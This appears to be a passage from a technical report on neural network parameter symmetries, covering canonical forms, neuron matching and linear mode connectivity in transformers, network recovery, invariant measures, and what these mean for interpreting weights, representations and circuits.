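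Different weights can describe the same function, and this still causes errors in methods that use the weights directly. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, trains a network on a second task while penalising changes to weights that seemed important for the first. Rügamer applied it to a network with 20 neurons whose first task needed only five. Redundant copies of neurons inflated the estimated importance about sevenfold, which made the network perform worse on the second task. Correcting the estimate for groups of equivalent neurons lowered the error on that task by about 0.125.

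## Comparing and interpreting trained weights

Before comparing the weights of two networks, or interpreting any single weight, we should remove the differences that do not affect the function a network computes. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this takes four steps.

### Reducing two networks to a standard form

The two networks below have one input, three hidden neurons and no output bias. Each neuron contributes v·max(0, wx + b), and the table lists (w, b, v).

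| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (2, −2, 1.5) | (−1, 0, 2) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Network B | (−5, 0, 0.4) | (1, −1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, 4) |

All nine weights differ, and the distance between the two weight vectors is 9.5.

1. **Remove neurons that have no effect.** The third neuron of A has an outgoing weight of zero. A neuron that is inactive on every possible input can go too. If a neuron's incoming weights are all zero, its output is constant, so we add that constant to the output bias.
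2. **Merge duplicates.** The second and third neurons of B both switch on at x = 1 and are active on the same side. Their contributions, max(0, x − 1) and 2·max(0, x − 1), add up to 3·max(0, x − 1).
3. **Rescale.** We give each neuron an incoming weight vector of length 1 and move the factor into the outgoing weight. For example, 1.5·max(0, 2x − 2) becomes 3·max(0, x − 1).
4. **Sort.** We order the neurons by incoming weight, and then by bias.

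Both networks reduce to the neurons (1, −1, 3) and (−1, 0, 2), so they compute the same function, 3·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, −x). The distance between their reduced parameters is now zero.

Two networks with the same standard form compute the same function, but networks with different standard forms may do so too. For example, the ramp that rises from 0 to 1 has two versions with reversed neurons, and these steps leave both unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that covers this case, using the identity max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2. For networks with one input, we add up v·|w| over all neurons that bend at the same point, whichever side they are active on, and collect the z/2 terms and constants into a single linear function. Two networks are equivalent exactly when these totals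 and linear functions agree. Both versions of the ramp have totals of 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1, and their linear function is the constant ½.

### The algorithm for tanh networks

The algorithm by Farrugia-Roberts for tanh networks with one hidden layer starts by removing redundant neurons. Each neuron contributes a·tanh(bx + c), and d is the output bias. The algorithm applies these rules until none of them fits:

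- If a = 0, set b and c to zero.
- If b = 0, add a·tanh(c) to d and set the neuron's weights to zero.
- If two neurons have the same b and c, add one outgoing weight to the other and set the first neuron's weights to zero.
- If two neurons have opposite b and c, do the same but subtract.

It then flips the signs of every remaining neuron with a negative b and sorts the neurons by decreasing b, then by decreasing c.

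In the network 2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(−x − 1) + 4·tanh(0.5), the last neuron has input weight b = 0, so its output is constant. The algorithm moves this constant, 4·tanh(0.5) ≈ 1.85, into the output bias. It then merges the other two neurons into (3 − 2)·tanh(−x − 1) and flips the signs to get −tanh(x + 1). This leaves one active neuron and two blank ones.

Applying the rules in a different order does not change the result. Every order ends with an irreducible network, and by Sussmann's theorem, flipping and sorting then give the same standard form. Rüger and Ossen's 1997 algorithm only flips and sorts, so it can give different results for equivalent networks that contain redundant neurons.

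Farrugia-Roberts expects the algorithm to work partially for other architectures, because neurons with zero, constant or proportional outputs are redundant in any feedforward layer. The rules require exact equality, so applying them to trained networks means choosing a tolerance. Deciding precisely how close a network is to a reducible one is computationally intractable.

Sorting can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights 1.00 and 1.01, outgoing weights 5 and −3, and equal biases. Raising the first incoming weight by 0.02 hardly changes the function, but it reverses the neurons' order, so the standard forms before and after the change are 11.3 apart. For networks that are similar but not equivalent, matching each neuron with its closest counterpart works better.

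### Matching neurons across training runs

Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa introduced in 2022, reorders the neurons of one network to make it resemble another. Its simplest version, weight matching, maximises the sum of products of corresponding weights. For the earlier pair of networks for |x|, with incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and outgoing weights of 1, the sum is 0 before one network's neurons are swapped and 4 after, so the method swaps them. Finding the best reordering of several layers together is NP-hard, so the method solves one layer at a time with the others fixed, and repeats. Other versions compare the neurons' activations on data or directly reduce the loss of the network formed by averaging the two.

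To judge an alignment, researchers usually measure the loss barrier. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define it as the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

L(tA + (1 − t)B) − [t·L(A) + (1 − t)·L(B)],

where L is the loss and A and B are the two weight settings. If the barrier is about zero and the two losses are similar, the networks are linearly mode connected.

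In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering is enough to remove the barrier between networks trained with SGD. Theus and colleagues report that the conjecture has been hard to prove, so the evidence for it is experimental. That evidence is strongest for shallow fully connected networks and some image networks. Git Re-Basin reached a zero barrier for modified ResNets with layer normalisation, and later work extended this to batch normalisation by recalibrating the stored statistics. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that linear connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision, and derives cases in which it fails.

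Reordering neurons cannot remove every barrier. The two-weight network has only one neuron, so there is nothing to reorder, yet the barrier between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) is 0.158. Rescaling both settings to (1, 1) removes it.

### Transformers need more than reordering

Transformers also have a rotational symmetry in the residual stream, the running vector that every attention and feedforward block reads from and adds to. Before each block, RMSNorm divides this vector by its root mean square, which rotation does not change. Once we merge RMSNorm's scaling weights into the next layer, we can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust every block's input and output weights to compensate. For a stream of width 512, these rotations have 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 degrees of freedom. Models with the older LayerNorm can be rewritten to use RMSNorm, so they have the same symmetry.

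Theus and colleagues aligned pairs of small transformers by combining such a rotation with reorderings of neurons and heads. They started from weight matching, then trained the alignment to lower the loss of networks interpolated between the two transformers. For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier fell to zero. When they restricted the residual stream to reorderings, it stayed at 0.45. Training left the reorderings of neurons and heads almost unchanged and improved the alignment mainly through small corrections to the rotation.

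*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the method to much larger models. It also used the freedom inside each attention head and transformed both models instead of only one.

| Models and data | No alignment | Weight matching | Best learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
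| Small GPT-2, BookCorpus (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet (Li and Shen) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M, WikiText (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B, WikiText (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

The barrier of 0.18 for Pythia-160M, which Li and Shen call near zero, means that the worst network on the line between the two models has a perplexity roughly 20% above the geometric mean of the endpoints' perplexities. Weight matching, which ignores the loss, hardly helped any of their models. Transforming one model can achieve the same alignment as transforming both, so the gain from transforming both must come from easier optimisation.

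The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B. Li and Shen suggest that the barrier depends on training data, initialisation and optimisation as well as size. The original conjecture, which allows only reordering, therefore has little support for transformers. With the larger set of symmetries, the evidence is good for some model families and weak for others. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarises the field similarly, reporting that linear connectivity typically fails for raw weights but often appears once symmetries are taken into account.

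Two networks with a low barrier between them can still compute different functions, and their matched neurons can have different roles. In the one-observation regression, every point on the straight line between the weights (5, 0) and (−3, 4) fits the observation exactly, so the barrier between them is zero. But at the input (1, 0), they predict 5 and −3 respectively.

### Networks built without symmetries

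We can also remove symmetries before training. If we fix w₂ = 1 in the two-weight network and train only w₁, the only exact fit is w₁ = 1. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) introduces two ways to modify standard architectures to reduce their symmetries. Separately trained networks of this kind were linearly mode connected without alignment, and Bayesian training was faster and more effective than for standard networks.

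Such changes can restrict which functions a network can compute. With w₂ fixed at 1, the two-weight network can no longer compute −max(0, x). *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) studies networks whose incoming weights are the sum of a fixed random part and a trained part. It proves that if the trained part is small enough, the network cannot approximate certain single neurons with a root-mean-square error below about 0.07, unless the number of hidden neurons or the size of their outgoing weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

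Removing symmetries also closes only the weight gap. The regression has no weight symmetries, and it still has infinitely many exact fits.

### Recovering a known network

Suppose the data come from a target network whose weights we want to recover. A network of the same size often gets stuck in a poor local minimum, while a wider one fits well but contains redundant neurons. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, use wider networks and then remove the redundancy:

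1. Train several wide "student" networks to reproduce the target's outputs.
2. Collect the incoming weight vectors of all their hidden neurons and group similar ones into clusters.
3. Keep the clusters that recur across students. Redundant neurons point in different directions in different students, but each student needs at least one copy of every target neuron.
4. Merge each cluster into one neuron, correct any remaining linear difference, and fine-tune.

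For a target with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of 20 students of the same size reached zero loss. With students at least twice as wide, the method recovered the target. Martinelli and colleagues tested the method on 150 artificial targets designed to be difficult, and recovered 118 of them with students four times as wide. Of the recovered networks, 111 had exactly the right number of neurons, and the other seven had at most four extra.

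The method also worked on target networks trained on real images. For an MNIST classifier with 256 hidden neurons and an asymmetric activation function, it returned 258 neurons, with an average cosine distance of 0.0002 between recovered and true incoming vectors. It worked less well for a ReLU classifier on CIFAR-10, where it returned 1.92 times as many neurons as the target had. The activation function limits how much of each incoming vector one can recover. An asymmetric function allows full recovery, but tanh leaves the vector's sign undetermined, and ReLU leaves its scale undetermined.

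These students are wider than the target requires, but the artificial tasks are not over-parameterised in the sense used elsewhere in this report, because each had 30,000 examples and even the largest student had only about 2,200 parameters. The method also needs the target's numerical outputs, not just its chosen class, and a training loss close to zero. Martinelli and colleagues say their results are limited to small networks because reaching such low losses in larger ones takes too much computation. With ordinary data there is usually no target network, so a neuron that recurs across runs may only reflect a bias of the training procedure.

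### Quantities that survive the symmetries

Networks A and B show which measurements depend only on the function.

| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Derivative with respect to the input at x = 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Product of weights along each path | 3, −2, 0 | −2, 1, 2 |
| The same products after merging and sorting | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| Largest weight by absolute value | 4, on a neuron with no effect | −5, on the neuron with the smaller slope |
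| Sum of squared weights | 32.3 | 44.7 |
| Hidden activations at x = 1 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |

Two networks that compute the same function have the same outputs and input gradients, but their individual weights, the ranking of those weights by magnitude, and raw distances between weight vectors can differ. For example, pruning the smallest weights would keep the incoming weight of 4 in network A, although its neuron has no effect on the output.

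Stock and Gribonval describe a ReLU network by its path products, which multiply the weights along every path from an input or a bias to an output. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its incoming weights and bias by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c, so each product stays the same. Reordering neurons permutes the products, and splitting a neuron divides its products among the copies, so we must merge duplicate neurons before comparing networks. Listing all the products is impractical for deep networks. An MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons has about 26,000 parameters but more than 211 million paths from input to output.

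The data may not determine a quantity even if it is invariant under every symmetry. For example, the input gradient of the regression is (w₁, w₂), which differs between exact fits. Supporting a claim about gradients therefore requires comparing several fits as well as using an invariant measure.

### What a wrong measure of importance costs

Elastic weight consolidation, a method for learning tasks in sequence, usually measures a weight's importance by the average squared derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to that weight. In the two-weight network with unit noise, the importances of w₁ and w₂ are w₂² and w₁². Both are 1 at (1, 1), but at (10, 0.1) they are 0.01 and 100. The method would therefore penalise a change in w₂ 10,000 times as strongly as an equal change in w₁ at (10, 0.1), even though the network computes the same function at both points.

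In Rügamer's experiment with redundant neurons, both tasks used the same hidden features, so the network needed to change only its output weights to learn the second task. However, the inflated importance estimates kept those weights too close to their old values. Correcting for equivalent neurons helped at all five penalty strengths tested (1 to 100). Rügamer presents the experiment as a targeted demonstration, not a broad benchmark, so it does not show how large the effect is in standard continual-learning tasks.

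### When equal outputs imply equal representations

Researchers often study a network's hidden activations, or representation, instead of its weights. Roeder and colleagues proved a theorem about models that give output y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final-layer feature vector of the input and g(y) is a vector for the output. If two such models have the same output distributions, their features f(x) are the same up to an invertible linear map.

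The proof compares two possible outputs, y and y′. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

(g(y) − g(y′))·f(x).

If two models have the same output distributions, these numbers agree for every pair of outputs. With M features, we choose M pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. These vectors form the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second, so Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Since L′ᵀ is invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), which is a linear map of f(x).

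A classifier with M features needs at least M + 1 classes for its features to be identifiable up to a linear map. With 512 features, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are far too few, but a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is large enough. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that the features of separately trained models came closer to being linear maps of each other with more data, larger networks and longer training.

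The proof also shows why two models with nearly equal outputs may have features that are not close to a linear map of each other. If the log-ratios differ by a vector e, the features can differ from a linear map of each other by up to ‖e‖ divided by the smallest singular value of L′. This bound is large if the output vectors hardly vary in some direction. The log-ratios of rare outputs can also differ greatly with little effect on the average loss. For example, changing a probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand hardly affects the loss but shifts the log-ratio by 4.6.

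A linear map can change angles and distances between features, so the theorem does not justify comparing those angles or distances. It also covers only the last layer. For hidden layers, Braun and colleagues studied patterns of similarity between hidden responses in linear networks. Theiss and colleagues extended this work to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer and proved that weight symmetries change hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by reversing these changes.

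These three changes are enough to make similarity measures misleading. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The solutions fell into two families whose similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated. They then took a network from one family, added a neuron with no outgoing weight, duplicated it and rescaled the copies. These changes preserved the network's function but made its similarity matrix resemble the other family's.

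Under suitable conditions, choosing the minimum-norm weights makes the similarity matrix unique again, even though neurons can still split. If a neuron splits into two copies scaled by √s and √(1 − s), the copies contribute s and 1 − s times what the original neuron contributed to the similarity of two inputs, so the total is unchanged. Features then count towards similarity in proportion to their contribution to the function. This result applies only when weight decay or something else gives reason to expect minimum-norm weights.

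### Are circuit explanations unique?

A circuit explanation describes how particular neurons, attention heads and connections produce a behaviour. Such explanations are not unique if all we know is the behaviour. Two hidden neurons can solve XOR on inputs of 0 and 1 in at least two ways:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The network on the left computes the difference between the inputs. The one on the right counts the active inputs, but outputs 0 if both are on. They give the same output on all four training inputs, but the input (2, 0) distinguishes them, because the left network outputs 2 and the right network outputs 0.

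A network's full input-output function does not determine its circuit. In one version of the ramp, both hidden neurons are inactive for negative inputs. In the other, both are active for those inputs, and their combined contribution cancels the output bias. Comparing outputs cannot distinguish the two versions, but recording the hidden neurons can. An explanation of the activations can therefore be correct for one trained network and wrong for another that computes the same function.

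Redundancy complicates explanations even within a single network. Theus and colleagues point out that an attention head can split into two heads with the same attention pattern, each providing part of the original head's output. If the parts are equal, removing one head removes only half of the original contribution, so ranking heads by the effect of removing them may place both too low.

Theus and colleagues avoid part of this ambiguity by describing a head by its query–key and value–output products instead of the four separate matrices. A claim about these products does not depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside the head. Rotating the residual stream still changes the entries of these products, so a claim about a single coordinate of the stream also needs evidence that this coordinate is special, such as a component that acts on each coordinate separately.
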